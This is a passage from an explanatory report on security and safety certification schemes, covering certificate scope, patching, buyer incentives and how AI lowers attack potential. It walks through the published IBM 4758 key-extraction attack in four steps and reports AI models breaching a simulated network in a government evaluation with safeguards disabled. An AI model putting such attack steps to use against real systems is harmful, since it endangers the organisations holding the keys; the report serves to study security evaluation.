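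An American buyer therefore relies mainly on the manufacturer's own checks and its fear of the consequences of a fault. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observed shortly before ISO 26262 was published that carmakers already had a lot to lose from unsafe electronics through lawsuits, warranty claims and damage to their brands. These pressures, however, are strongest after a fault becomes known.

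### Inside or outside assessors

The best argument for internal assessors is that they know the product. Van Eikema Hommes points out that truly independent reviewers may have too little experience with a design to recognise its risks. The development team naturally presents evidence that the system is safe, and an outsider who sees only that evidence may not notice what is missing. An employee who has worked on several generations of steering systems is more likely to remember how an earlier one failed. Employees can also attend design meetings from the start, and the company worries less about showing them confidential code.

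But internal assessors work for a company that wants to start production on time. An I3 assessor and the developers have different managers, but both managers ultimately answer to the same chief executive. Helmig notes that a safety manager's authority depends partly on the ability to withstand opposing opinions. Internal assessors may also share their colleagues' assumptions, for example about what drivers can control. Boeing employees who approved work on the company's aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator were in a similar position.

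An outside assessor has seen other companies' designs and has a career that does not depend on the supplier. Customers can also recognise the assessor's name, but they can't easily judge how independent a supplier's own safety department is. The supplier still chooses and pays the outside firm, so hiring one reduces the conflict of interest without removing it.

Assessors, whether internal or external, will probably find more if they do some of the analysis themselves. Van Eikema Hommes suggested that an independent team should carry out its own hazard analysis instead of concentrating on checking the developers' safety case, their documented argument that the product is safe. If the two analyses disagree about the steering, the company has found either a missing hazard or a difference in judgement that it needs to resolve. A separate analysis takes longer than reviewing documents, but it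 makes the assessors less dependent on what the developers thought of. For an ASIL D system, it would be sensible for outsiders to do this analysis and for internal experts to examine the design in detail.

### The third edition

The first edition of ISO 26262 appeared in 2011. The second, published in 2018, extended the standard to lorries, buses and motorcycles and added guidance on semiconductors. ISO is now working on a third edition. DIN's *Road vehicles* dates the start of the project for part 3 to October 2024. Part 3 covers hazard analysis and will be retitled "Product development at the item level".

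The new edition is not close to publication. On 3 March 2026, ISO closed comments on the second working draft of part 1 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which defines the vocabulary, and in mid-2026 it listed part 7, on production and operation, at the same stage. National standards bodies normally have to vote on a later draft before ISO can publish. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027, with updates on artificial intelligence, but that date now looks optimistic. The draft exempts systems already in development when the new edition comes out, so cars designed to the 2018 edition will still go on sale for years afterwards.

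## What a certificate covers and how long it holds

A certificate for a firewall, a pump controller or a steering chip attests roughly that one version of the product, in one configuration, met a set of requirements when assessors examined it by a given method. Each part of that statement limits what a buyer can rely on.

A Common Criteria certificate for a firewall covers a single firmware release with a specific set of restrictive settings. The evaluators have not examined the next release. The vendor often describes the settings in a supplement to the ordinary manuals, and according to Patel, administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. Their firewall may never have been in the configuration that the laboratory tested. Even evaluators, who have the Security Target and the test plan, sometimes get stuck following the vendor's instructions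 and have to reset the device.

A certificate covers the requirements that the vendor claimed, and the evaluation method determines how thoroughly evaluators looked for problems. Mariia Bakhtina, who studies certification at Masaryk University, warned Mirko Zorz (2026) in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that most people hear "certified" as a verdict on the whole product. She expects a procurement manager to look first for the exact version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and whatever the vendor declared out of scope. A Security Target can run to about 100 pages, so finding these could take a newcomer more than an hour. It won't show whether the certificate is active or what flaws researchers have found since the evaluation.

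### Why EAL, SL and ASIL cannot be ranked

The three standards grade different things, so buyers who use the grade as a shortcut cannot meaningfully convert a grade from one standard to another.

| | EAL (Common Criteria) | SL (IEC 62443) | ASIL (ISO 26262) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | How deeply evaluators examined the product | How strong an attacker the protections are meant to resist | How much rigour a hazard demands of development |
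| Scale | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 | A to D |
| What a higher grade adds | More evidence and testing of the same functions | More security features | Stricter development methods, hardware targets and independent checks |
| What it leaves open | Whether the product has the functions the buyer needs | Whether a skilled attacker has tried to defeat the features | Whether somebody could attack the product deliberately |

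Suppose a company sells an EAL6 password checker, an SL3 pump controller and an ASIL D steering unit. The password checker may do nothing but check passwords, a skilled attacker may never have tested the controller, and the steering unit may install any firmware a stranger sends it. The grades don't show which product is the most secure or the safest, because each grade measures something different.

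An ASIL also depends on where a part is used. The same chip needs much less rigour in the interior lighting than in the steering, because the hazard is much smaller. A car's ASIL D steering is therefore not necessarily safer than its ASIL B headlights. If the engineers graded both hazards correctly, both systems may leave an acceptable risk.

The closest match across the standards is between SL, the IEC 62443 security level, and AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria grade for vulnerability analysis, since both refer to an attacker's strength. But evaluators award an AVA_VAN grade after trying to break into the product, whereas an SL certificate is based mainly on a list of features.

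Anderson and Fuloria object to any single scale, writing that "security is not a scalar". For example, a product that encrypts a plant's control signals could earn a high EAL for its encryption even if an attacker could block the signals. It would be of little use to a waterworks, where keeping the pumps running matters far more than keeping their speed secret.

### What lies outside the boundary

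A vendor can obtain an accurate certificate for a configuration that few customers use. Anderson and Fuloria write that the evaluation of Windows NT, a Microsoft operating system of the 1990s, covered workstations without disks. Such a machine is useful mainly as a terminal for a server, but customers typically ran Windows on computers with disks. They mention the case in one sentence without details of the evaluation, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of what vendors usually do.

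The boundary can also exclude a function that every customer uses, such as the password checks that the firewall's vendor left to the customer's user directory. An intruder who takes over the directory can log in and switch off the filtering without exploiting any flaw in the firewall. Leaving the checks to the directory is reasonable because large organisations want to manage accounts in one place. But Patel worries that a vendor can make many such choices, each defensible, until the evaluation covers little that matters.

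The best-documented case is the IBM 4758, a hardware security module. Banks use such modules to store cryptographic keys and to control what staff can do with the keys. The 4758 was the first product to reach level 4, the highest, under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. To open it, a thief would have had to get past tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

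The evaluation did not include the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM software that controlled access to the keys. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains how an insider could use the CCA to extract the keys. The module protected important keys with triple-DES, which uses a 112-bit key made of two 56-bit halves. Triple-DES encrypts with the left half, decrypts with the right and encrypts with the left again. If the halves are identical, the decryption cancels out the first encryption and leaves single DES, an older and much weaker method. IBM had continued to allow identical halves for compatibility.

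The software refused to export a 112-bit key under the protection of a 56-bit key, because an attacker could break the weaker key and read the stronger one. But it did not check that the two halves of a key belonged together. The attack therefore took four steps:

1. The insider had the module generate two single-DES keys.
2. The insider found both by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
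3. The insider joined half of one to half of the other to make a 112-bit key whose value was already known.
4. The module accepted this as a full-strength key and exported the bank's other keys under it, and the insider decrypted them.

Searching for an unknown 112-bit key could take up to 2¹¹² attempts. None of the physical protection stopped the attacker from searching for two 56-bit keys instead, which takes at most 2 × 2⁵⁶, or 2⁵⁷, attempts, a tiny fraction of the work that the key length implied.

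The certificate remained accurate because nobody had broken the hardware. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers did not know that the certificate did not cover the software, and IBM made little effort to tell them. Anderson and Bond belonged to the group that found the flaws, so they are well placed to explain the attack but are not neutral about the scheme.

### Why certified parts do not make a certified whole

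Certifying the CCA software would have helped, but a bank cannot assume that two certified parts are secure together. Suppose the firewall and the user directory both have certificates. The firewall's vendor assumes that the directory identifies people correctly. The directory's vendor assumes that something else, such as a firewall, keeps hostile traffic away from it. Each laboratory accepts the vendor's assumption without testing it, so neither examines what happens to one product when the other fails.

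The two evaluated configurations may also be incompatible. If the firewall's configuration permits only a recent encryption method and the directory's offers only an older one, the operator has to change one of them so the products can communicate. The certificate for the changed product then no longer covers it.

In 1970 a US defence task force chaired by Willis Ware, reporting on how to protect classified information in shared computers, doubted that tests could show that the boundary between certified and uncertified parts would hold. It urged more caution the more sensitive the information was. Murdoch and colleagues concluded in 2012 that there was still no general technique for reasoning about systems whose parts deserve different degrees of trust.

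The Ware report proposed certifying a system's design, certifying each installation, and repeating both from time to time. Certifying an installation would include its communication links and its operators' procedures. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 cover only the design. Among the schemes for IEC 62443, ISASecure's new programme for plants in operation comes closest to certifying an installation.

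Smartcards show that a product can be certified using the certification of its parts, if somebody pays for the extra evaluation. Typically, one company has the chip certified and another has the software that runs on it certified. The software evaluators reuse the chip's results, but they also check that the programmers followed the chipmaker's security instructions, and they test the combined product by attacking it. This is feasible because a card has few layers and its makers share information. A company that connects products from thirty vendors would have to do much of the equivalent work itself.

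### Patel's nine kinds of failure

Anderson and Fuloria attribute certification's failures mainly to who pays and who bears the risk. Patel sorts the problems in the laboratory's own work into nine classes, which the table groups by stage.

| Stage | Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Making the claims | Scope | The boundary includes parts the vendor cannot document or excludes parts that customers need |
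| | Profile conformance | The product lacks something that the Protection Profile requires |
| | Requirement coverage | The product does not behave as the Security Target describes |
| Supplying the evidence | Assurance evidence | The vendor's documents or the laboratory's records do not support the result |
| | Cryptography | The vendor cannot prove its claims about algorithms, randomness or keys that depend on other companies' parts |
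| Testing | Functional testing | Evaluators test less thoroughly where the product is hard to test |
| | Vulnerability analysis | The search for flaws is narrower than buyers imagine |
| After the laboratory | Guidance | Customers cannot reach the evaluated configuration or stay in it |
| | Drift | The product and its settings change while the certificate stays the same |

A typical failure of requirement coverage concerns cipher suites, the combinations of methods that two devices can use to encrypt a connection. For example, the Security Target lists twelve, but the evaluator tries them and finds that the device supports only nine. Often somebody copied the list from an earlier product or a specification sheet; the vendor has rarely lied. The mistake is expensive because testing has to stop while the vendor amends the document and the reviewers look at it again. The vendor could have found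 it at little cost by running the laboratory's tests, which are public for these products.

Functional testing is uneven because evaluators can control some connections better than others. An evaluator connecting to the firewall can vary every detail of the connection from their own computer. When the firewall has to connect to another machine, its menus may offer almost no control, and Patel describes copying test tools onto the device to get around this. These connections tend to be tested less thoroughly, but the certificate records the same pass.

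To test whether a device's cryptographic keys are unpredictable, evaluators need a long run of raw output from its source of randomness. This is often more than the device can store, so they write scripts that move the data to another computer piece by piece.

Patel argues that vendors could prevent seven of the nine failures. The other two, the narrow vulnerability analysis and the drift after certification, result from how Common Criteria works. His most useful suggestion is a command that shows an administrator whether the device is currently in its evaluated configuration. This would reveal drift, but an old certificate still would not apply to new software.

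The taxonomy is a good guide to what can go wrong, but Patel doesn't say how often it does. He draws on published documents and on his own work at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. He had the least direct experience of vulnerability analysis, the class that matters most for judging whether an attacker could break in.

### When a certified product needs a patch

Suppose the firewall has a certificate for version 5.2.0, and a researcher discovers that anyone can bypass its login. The vendor releases a fix the next day as version 5.2.1. If a procurement rule requires the certified version, the operator has to either break the rule or keep running a firewall with a known hole. Delaying the update is riskier than running 5.2.0 was before the release, because attackers can now compare the two versions to see what the vendor changed.

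Flaws can become public after a widely used product is certified. Windows Server 2003 with Service Pack 2 received an EAL4+ certificate in February 2008. That October, Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw that let attackers take control of the system over a network, and the Conficker worm soon exploited it. In the Masaryk team's data, about six in ten of the flaws matched to certified products other than smartcards became public after certification.

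On security grounds, the operator should usually install the patch after a quick test. The old certificate covers a version now known to be vulnerable, and an urgent fix typically changes only a small part of it. A procurement rule that penalises installing the patch needs an exception. It is still worth reviewing patches afterwards, since a hurried fix can introduce another flaw.

The three regimes handle updates differently. Under Common Criteria, the vendor analyses how a change affects the evaluated functions. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it can extend the certificate to the new version without another evaluation. A major change needs a re-evaluation, which can reuse earlier results. EUCC, the EU's scheme, also lets a vendor have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product and then use it to release certain patches, including fixes for critical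 flaws. This should reduce delays, although Patel points out that the newer mechanisms still refer to a named version.

IEC 62443 relies more on the supplier's process. ISASecure also ties its product certificates to a version, but its certificate for the development process covers how the supplier handles flaws and updates. Anderson and Fuloria had urged certifiers of control systems to check this. If the water company patches its pump controller, the process certificate is still evidence that the supplier had a sound way of making the patch, though possibly nobody outside the supplier has examined the patch itself. The company may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install the patch, because a failed update could stop the pumps.

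ISO 26262 requires the developer to analyse how a change could affect safety and to repeat the affected work. A steering supplier that holds a voluntary certificate must also ask the certifier whether it covers the new version. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, a government authority assesses how the carmaker manages software updates. The carmaker must go back to the authority if an update affects something that the vehicle's approval covers.

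Certifying the process seems the best way to handle frequent updates, as long as buyers understand that it provides less evidence about any particular release. Patching quickly is also about to become a legal duty in the EU. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to manage vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, and the European Commission expects it to apply in full from 11 December 2027 (*Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

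AI is also increasing the number of patches. ENISA (2026) reports that one unnamed organisation registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. This is one organisation's account, and many of the flaws may be minor, but a certification body that reviews changes by hand could not keep up with the fixes for even a small share of them.

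### What AI does to "basic" attack potential

A certificate can also become misleading when the product hasn't changed, because attackers get better. This is harder to notice than a patch, which shows that the product has changed. AI can greatly reduce the time and skill an attack needs, which are two of the five factors that Common Criteria evaluators score.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations. The review distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, where exploiting means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen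 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, but they had also begun spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

A model that is better at exploiting known flaws is enough to affect the lowest grades of vulnerability analysis, which concentrate on flaws that are already public. A product can pass with some of these flaws because nobody has published a working attack and writing one would take an expert. That reason no longer holds if a model can write the attack from the public description.

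The effect on the scores can be large. The attack on the firewall's login, which an expert developed in three weeks, scored a total of 14 points. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a model allows a less skilled attacker to do the same in three days.

| Factor | Expert without AI | With a model whose developer restricts access | With a model on general sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 1 | 1 |
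| Skill | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **15** | **8** |

The methodology gives 7 points for equipment that is hard to get because somebody controls its distribution, and a restricted model arguably fits that description. Since evaluators use the easiest attack, the firewall would keep its 14 points and pass AVA_VAN.3. Once a similar model went on general sale, the score would fall to 8, and the same firewall would fail every grade. A model developer's decision about whom to sell to could decide whether another company's firewall deserves its certificate. Safeguards that make a model refuse to help attackers would slow this down, but ENISA expected in July 2026 that models anyone can download might match frontier models within nine to twelve months.

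More recent tests suggest that AI can do more than exploit known flaws. Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research systems in every completed run, in a median of 15.4 hours and at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra also always succeeded, in a median of 42.6 hours, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models devised new techniques and built their own tools. On the Common Criteria scale, an attack that takes less than a day, as GPT-6.2 Astra's typically did, scores zero for time.

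The task was easier than a real attack. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test still shows how cheap skilled work has become, but not how a model would do against a particular certified product.

Chips and smartcards are probably less exposed for now. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, Axel York Poschmann argues that hardware flaws still demand specialist expertise. An attacker also needs the card itself and perhaps a laser, which a language model can't provide. Smartcards have their own scale, summarised by GlobalPlatform (2026), which scores developing an attack separately from repeating it. A card needs at least 16 points to count as resisting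 even a basic attacker. AI could reduce the points for analysing measurements or planning the attack, but leave those for access and equipment unchanged. However, cards and security modules also run software, which was the weak point in the IBM 4758.

No scheme seems to have announced a change to its scoring because of AI. The European Commission acknowledges that AI lowers the "expertise, time and resources" attackers need, which are close to the factors evaluators score. Yet its plan focuses on faster patching, testing AI models and building European capacity, and does not mention attack potential in certification. ENISA, which helps run EUCC, does not mention attack potential in certification in its July paper either.

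The Common Criteria community is working on related questions. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), from the programme of its annual conference, a project called ISO/IEC 25959 will apply attack potential to products based on deep learning, which concerns attacks on AI rather than attacks by it. Another talk, ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026), covered how a laboratory uses AI in its own work. Evaluators who attacked products with the same models criminals use would probably produce more realistic scores, even if the tables didn't change.

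That would help with new certificates but not with those already issued. Murdoch and colleagues proposed that an advance in criminals' abilities should trigger recertification. EUCC has a procedure that could serve this purpose. It lets a certification body reassess an unchanged product because the threats to it have changed, with most of the effort going into vulnerability analysis. But a vendor has little reason to ask for a reassessment, since its product might lose the certificate.

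## Why manufacturers seek certification

Manufacturers mostly pay for certificates to win sales or because a customer or a law requires them. atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* is a laboratory manager's account of what software vendors told him. One vendor said its developers needed to remember that the end goal was sales. Another took a harder evaluation route because many of its customers asked for a specific assurance level.

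### Lemons and signals

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 why a good manufacturer might want a certificate even if nobody demanded one. Anderson and Fuloria retell his example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000. The sellers know which are which, but the buyers don't, so a buyer might offer the average, $1,500. Hardly anyone with a reliable car will sell at that price, so most of the remaining cars are lemons, and the price falls towards $1,000. In the same way, a company that spends money on securing its pump controllers can be unable to charge more for them if waterworks cannot tell them from insecure ones.

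A certificate can solve this problem by signalling quality, but only if it costs a good producer less than a bad one. The table uses invented numbers for two makers of pump controllers. Each would earn an extra €300,000 from a certificate, before paying for it.

| | Good maker | Bad maker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of passing a strict examination | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| Net result | Gains €200,000 | Loses €100,000 |
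| Cost of passing a lax examination | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Net result | Gains €250,000 | Gains €250,000 |

A manufacturer with a good product already has the necessary records and few flaws to fix, while one with a bad product would have to redesign it. If the examination is strict, only the manufacturer with the good product applies, so buyers can rely on the certificate. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate if the examination is lax, because both manufacturers apply. Raising the certifier's fee would not help buyers tell the products apart, because both manufacturers would pay it.

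The extra profit from a certificate also has to lie between the two makers' costs. If it were €500,000, the bad maker would apply even under the strict examination. Buyers would benefit if that maker spent the €400,000 on repairing its controller, but not if it spent the money on better paperwork.

A lax certificate can even become a bad sign. Suppose it costs €50,000 but would bring the good maker only €40,000, because customers already trust that maker. Then only the unknown bad maker will buy one.

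### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Something like this seems to have happened with TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals for websites to display. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million popular ones. It found that 50 of the 924 certified sites, or 5.4%, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

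By Bayes' rule, a seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found the reverse, with about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites having the seal compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones.

Edelman's ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software entered a new email address in each site's forms to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Anderson and Fuloria describe the sites that failed as malicious, which is too strong for some of them, because a site could fail by sending too many emails, which TRUSTe's rules did not limit. Complex sites have more ways to fail, but TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

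TRUSTe (2006) disputed his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures are some evidence that the checks had an effect, but not that TRUSTe turned away the right sites. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015), the US consumer protection agency, later settled a complaint alleging that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised.

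A rival seal, BBBOnLine, charged similar fees but examined applicants more closely. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, which is too few to be sure that the seal did better than chance. It had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new ones after attracting few members.

Websites may keep paying for a worthless seal because, Edelman suggests, many visitors are slow to learn to ignore it. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies that gave its seal a good reputation, and later members benefited from this. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate.

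### Government purchasing

A government can create demand for certificates by refusing to buy products without them. The US policy CNSSP 11 applies to national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, weapons, military command and classified information, but not routine administration such as payroll. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership’s Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), the policy's February 2025 edition requires departments to choose commercial IT products for these systems from NIAP's Product Compliant List.

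The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State are among the buyers that use NIAP's product list (NSA, 2023). Being listed can also lead to further sales, because the NSA adds a product to its *CSfC Components List* only after NIAP has listed it. The NSA's list covers commercial products that agencies can combine in layers to protect classified information.

From July 2002, an earlier version of the policy made evaluation compulsory for new purchases. GAO (2006), the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the number of products NIAP had evaluated rose from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. The programme was young and might have grown anyway, but the timing suggests the rule contributed to the increase.

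CNSS's *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003) ruled out blanket waivers but let an agency defer compliance for a particular product and use, normally for up to a year. The agency had to explain why no evaluated product would do, and to require the vendor to submit the product for evaluation as a condition of purchase. Agencies could not defer compliance for encryption products. The head of the agency approved the request or delegated the decision to its chief information officer, so an agency could grant its own exception. If the product later failed its evaluation, the chief information officer could accept the risk and let the agency keep using it.

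Jackson reports in *The Common Criteria* that Richard Smith, a computer scientist who studied 860 evaluations, concluded that agencies found the requirement reasonably easy to evade. Smith also found that 49% of the vendors that had taken part since 2002 appeared to have dropped out, even after he allowed for mergers and business failures. He cites $250,000 and two years as typical for an evaluation, and a vendor has less reason to spend that much if its customers can buy the product without one.

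Some exceptions were probably unavoidable. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten told GAO that the listed versions were not the latest, and seven told it that the list lacked products they needed. UCCO, a Defense Department office that handles approvals of communications equipment, called the rule a mandate but then strongly recommended certified components "when they are available".

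### Large private buyers

A big enough buyer can impose a similar rule. In 2009 the oil company Shell agreed to promote Achilles, a certificate that the security firm Wurldtech issued for control equipment, in its purchasing requirements and in the tests it runs before accepting equipment from a factory. This gave suppliers that wanted Shell's business a strong reason to get certified.

Wurldtech's advertising urged plant owners to insist on Achilles certification as a "NO cost effort" to improve security. The supplier paid for the certificate but could pass the cost on in its prices. It might also have to pay for several certificates if buyers favoured different ones. Anderson and Fuloria note that one ABB controller already had both Achilles and a rival certificate, MUSIC. They add that these early schemes tested basic network protocols, not the design of the whole control system.

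Plant owners' tenders now often refer to IEC 62443. ISASecure advertises its certificates as a way to show that products meet owners' purchasing requirements. Private tenders are rarely published, so it is hard to check how many owners require a certificate. A useful tender for the water company's pump controller would ask for a certificate to part 4-2 at SL2 for the exact model and version, and another to part 4-1 for the supplier's development process.

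### Carmakers and product liability

Carmakers usually make ISO 26262 a condition of their contracts with suppliers. A carmaker ordering power steering gives the supplier the safety goals and their ASILs. The standard also requires the two companies to sign a development interface agreement, which sets out who will do which safety work, which documents they will exchange and who will assess the result. The carmaker can audit the supplier itself, and the supplier makes similar demands of its chipmaker. None of this requires a certificate, but a supplier can use a certificate for its development process to answer some of the same questions from several carmakers.

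Product liability gives both companies another reason to comply. Under EU law, a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless. Both the carmaker and the maker of a defective component can be liable, but the component's maker has a defence if the fault lay in the car's design or the carmaker's instructions. A written record of who specified what could therefore determine which company pays.

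A manufacturer can also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This argument would be hard to make if the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 would have revealed it. A court could still find a product defective even if the supplier followed the standard, but a supplier that ignored it would have more difficulty defending itself.

A new EU directive on product liability, 2024/2853, will increase the pressure on manufacturers. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. This will make well-kept safety records more valuable, although they could also help the injured person's case.

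### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require outside assessment of some products. It applies to most products with software or a network connection, but not to vehicles covered by type approval. Manufacturers may assess most products themselves, but the rules are stricter for products that matter more to security, as the table shows.

| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
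|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Photo editors, computer games, most industrial controllers | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Password managers, operating systems, routers | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised European standards, common specifications or a suitable EU certification scheme; otherwise a third party |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection systems, tamper-resistant microcontrollers | A third party |
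| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways, hardware security modules | A third party; the Commission can make an EU certificate compulsory |

The third party is normally a notified body. For a firewall, the manufacturer can instead use a certificate from a suitable EU scheme, such as EUCC. If no recognised standard exists for a class I product, its manufacturer may need an outside assessment instead of assessing the product itself.

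The Act entered into force in December 2024. Its rules on notifying assessment bodies have applied since 11 June 2026, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The other duties, including conformity assessment before sale, apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for breaking the main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

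The firewall's vendor will therefore need a third-party assessment, but the pump controller's maker probably won't. The Commission's 2022 proposal listed industrial controllers among the products subject to stricter assessment, but the final law left them out. Demand for IEC 62443 certificates will still depend mainly on customers.

### Insurance

Insurers, who helped start certification, face a version of Akerlof's problem because people who know they are at high risk are more likely to buy insurance. Life insurers therefore require a medical examination, and a plant's insurer could ask for certified equipment for the same reason.

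ISASecure advertises that its certificates can show that a product meets insurers' requirements. It names no insurer, and no published policy seems to require an IEC 62443 certificate or offer a discount for one. Insurers may have private requirements, but they would learn little from a controller's certificate about how well a plant is run. Having both a certificate and insurance might also make an owner less careful.

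### Buyers who bear the losses

Anderson and Fuloria argue that certification should work better in industrial control than in banking or government. In some countries, banks used claims about the security of chip cards to make customers pay for fraud, though the customers had no say in how the cards were evaluated. A plant owner chooses the equipment and also pays if a saboteur damages the plant, so it should insist on a certificate that reduces its risk.

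Owners do bear large losses, but not all of them. If an intruder contaminates the water supply, the residents suffer most, and the company may not be able to compensate them fully. An owner that considers only its own losses will buy less security than the public needs.

The argument also assumes that owners are well informed and powerful, as Shell is. A small waterworks may have no security specialist and must buy whatever suppliers offer. It can benefit from Shell's demands if suppliers sell everyone the same certified controller, though Shell may not ask for the features that a waterworks needs most. Even large owners know much less about a supplier's source code than about their own plants.

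Suppliers know more about their products than owners do, and Anderson and Fuloria think this is the only information problem an industrial scheme has to solve. But regulators, insurers and residents also depend on the equipment, and they can't easily see how the owner uses it.

Buyers who bear the losses from security failures may still not pay for better certificates. Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006), in *Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, interviewed vendors, laboratories, officials and users. They heard that users already bore the cost of security failures but would not pay more for evaluated products unless evaluation reduced that cost. Interviewees from every group thought it would help to shift some liability to vendors, laboratories or the government, for example through a warranty.

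This is nearly the opposite of Anderson and Fuloria's advice, which relies on owners bearing the losses. A warranty would give vendors and laboratories a reason to look harder for flaws, but could make owners less careful. Sharing the loss, as insurers and customers do under a policy with a deductible, seems better than putting it all on one side. Larsen and colleagues found no analysis of who might underwrite such warranties.

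The certificates issued since then do not suggest that industrial buyers have been very demanding. Most of those on ISASecure's lists are only at SL1. Some owners may do their own tests instead, so the lists are not conclusive.

### When buyers check only that a certificate exists

If buyers check only whether a product is on a list, the vendor's best choice is the cheapest evaluation that gets the product listed. Smith told vendors that they probably would not want a higher EAL than their competitors, and that the lowest level might be enough for a cheaper product. "We're just going through the motions," Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, told the trade magazine GCN in 2007.

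Vendors can also narrow the evaluation. GAO found that if evaluators discovered a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove the feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. The product could still be listed, and customers could still use the feature. Vendors had to fix flaws in the remaining features, and NIAP officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. So even a reluctant vendor may improve its product, but it has a reason to exclude the difficult parts from evaluation.

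A recent example is Ivanti Connect Secure, a virtual private network (VPN) product that connects users to an organisation's network through an encrypted tunnel. Ivanti had it evaluated against the profile for network devices instead of the one for VPNs, so the certificate did not cover its main function. This was unusual, since more than 97% of the VPN products on NIAP's list had been evaluated against a VPN profile.

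In January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws in the product that attackers were already exploiting. The NSA, which runs NIAP, issued an emergency directive about the product on 29 January. The laboratory retested it with Ivanti's patches in early February, but Ivanti then disclosed another flaw and replaced the patches. NIAP officials certified the product on 23 February and said they did not know about the new flaw or the replacement patches.

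The DoD Office of Inspector General told NIAP about the problem in May 2024, but the product was still on the list at the end of July 2025. NIAP then removed the version it had certified in 2024, but not a newer one it had certified in June 2025. Agencies that relied on the list could have bought a product the NSA had warned them about.

NIAP has since tightened its rules. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* explains that, since February 2025, the profile must cover a product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". NIAP also agreed to show on its list, by February 2026, which of each product's features laboratories had and had not tested. A buyer could then see which features to leave switched off without reading the whole Security Target.

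## When the manufacturer pays the assessor

A firewall vendor chooses the laboratory that examines its product, negotiates the price and pays the bill. Makers of pump controllers and steering systems do much the same if they want certificates. The assessor therefore has a financial reason to please the company it assesses, and usually loses nothing directly if a certificate misleads a buyer.

### What certification costs and who pays

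Common Criteria has the best-documented prices, although most of them are old. Larsen and colleagues reported in 2006 that an evaluation could cost from $30,000 to more than $1 million. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, an undated University of Texas lecture, gives $100,000 to $170,000 for EAL2 and $300,000 to $750,000 for EAL4. According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), vendors often raise the cost by claiming features that agencies do not need. A design that confines security functions to a few modules can lower the cost, because the laboratory may need to examine only those modules.

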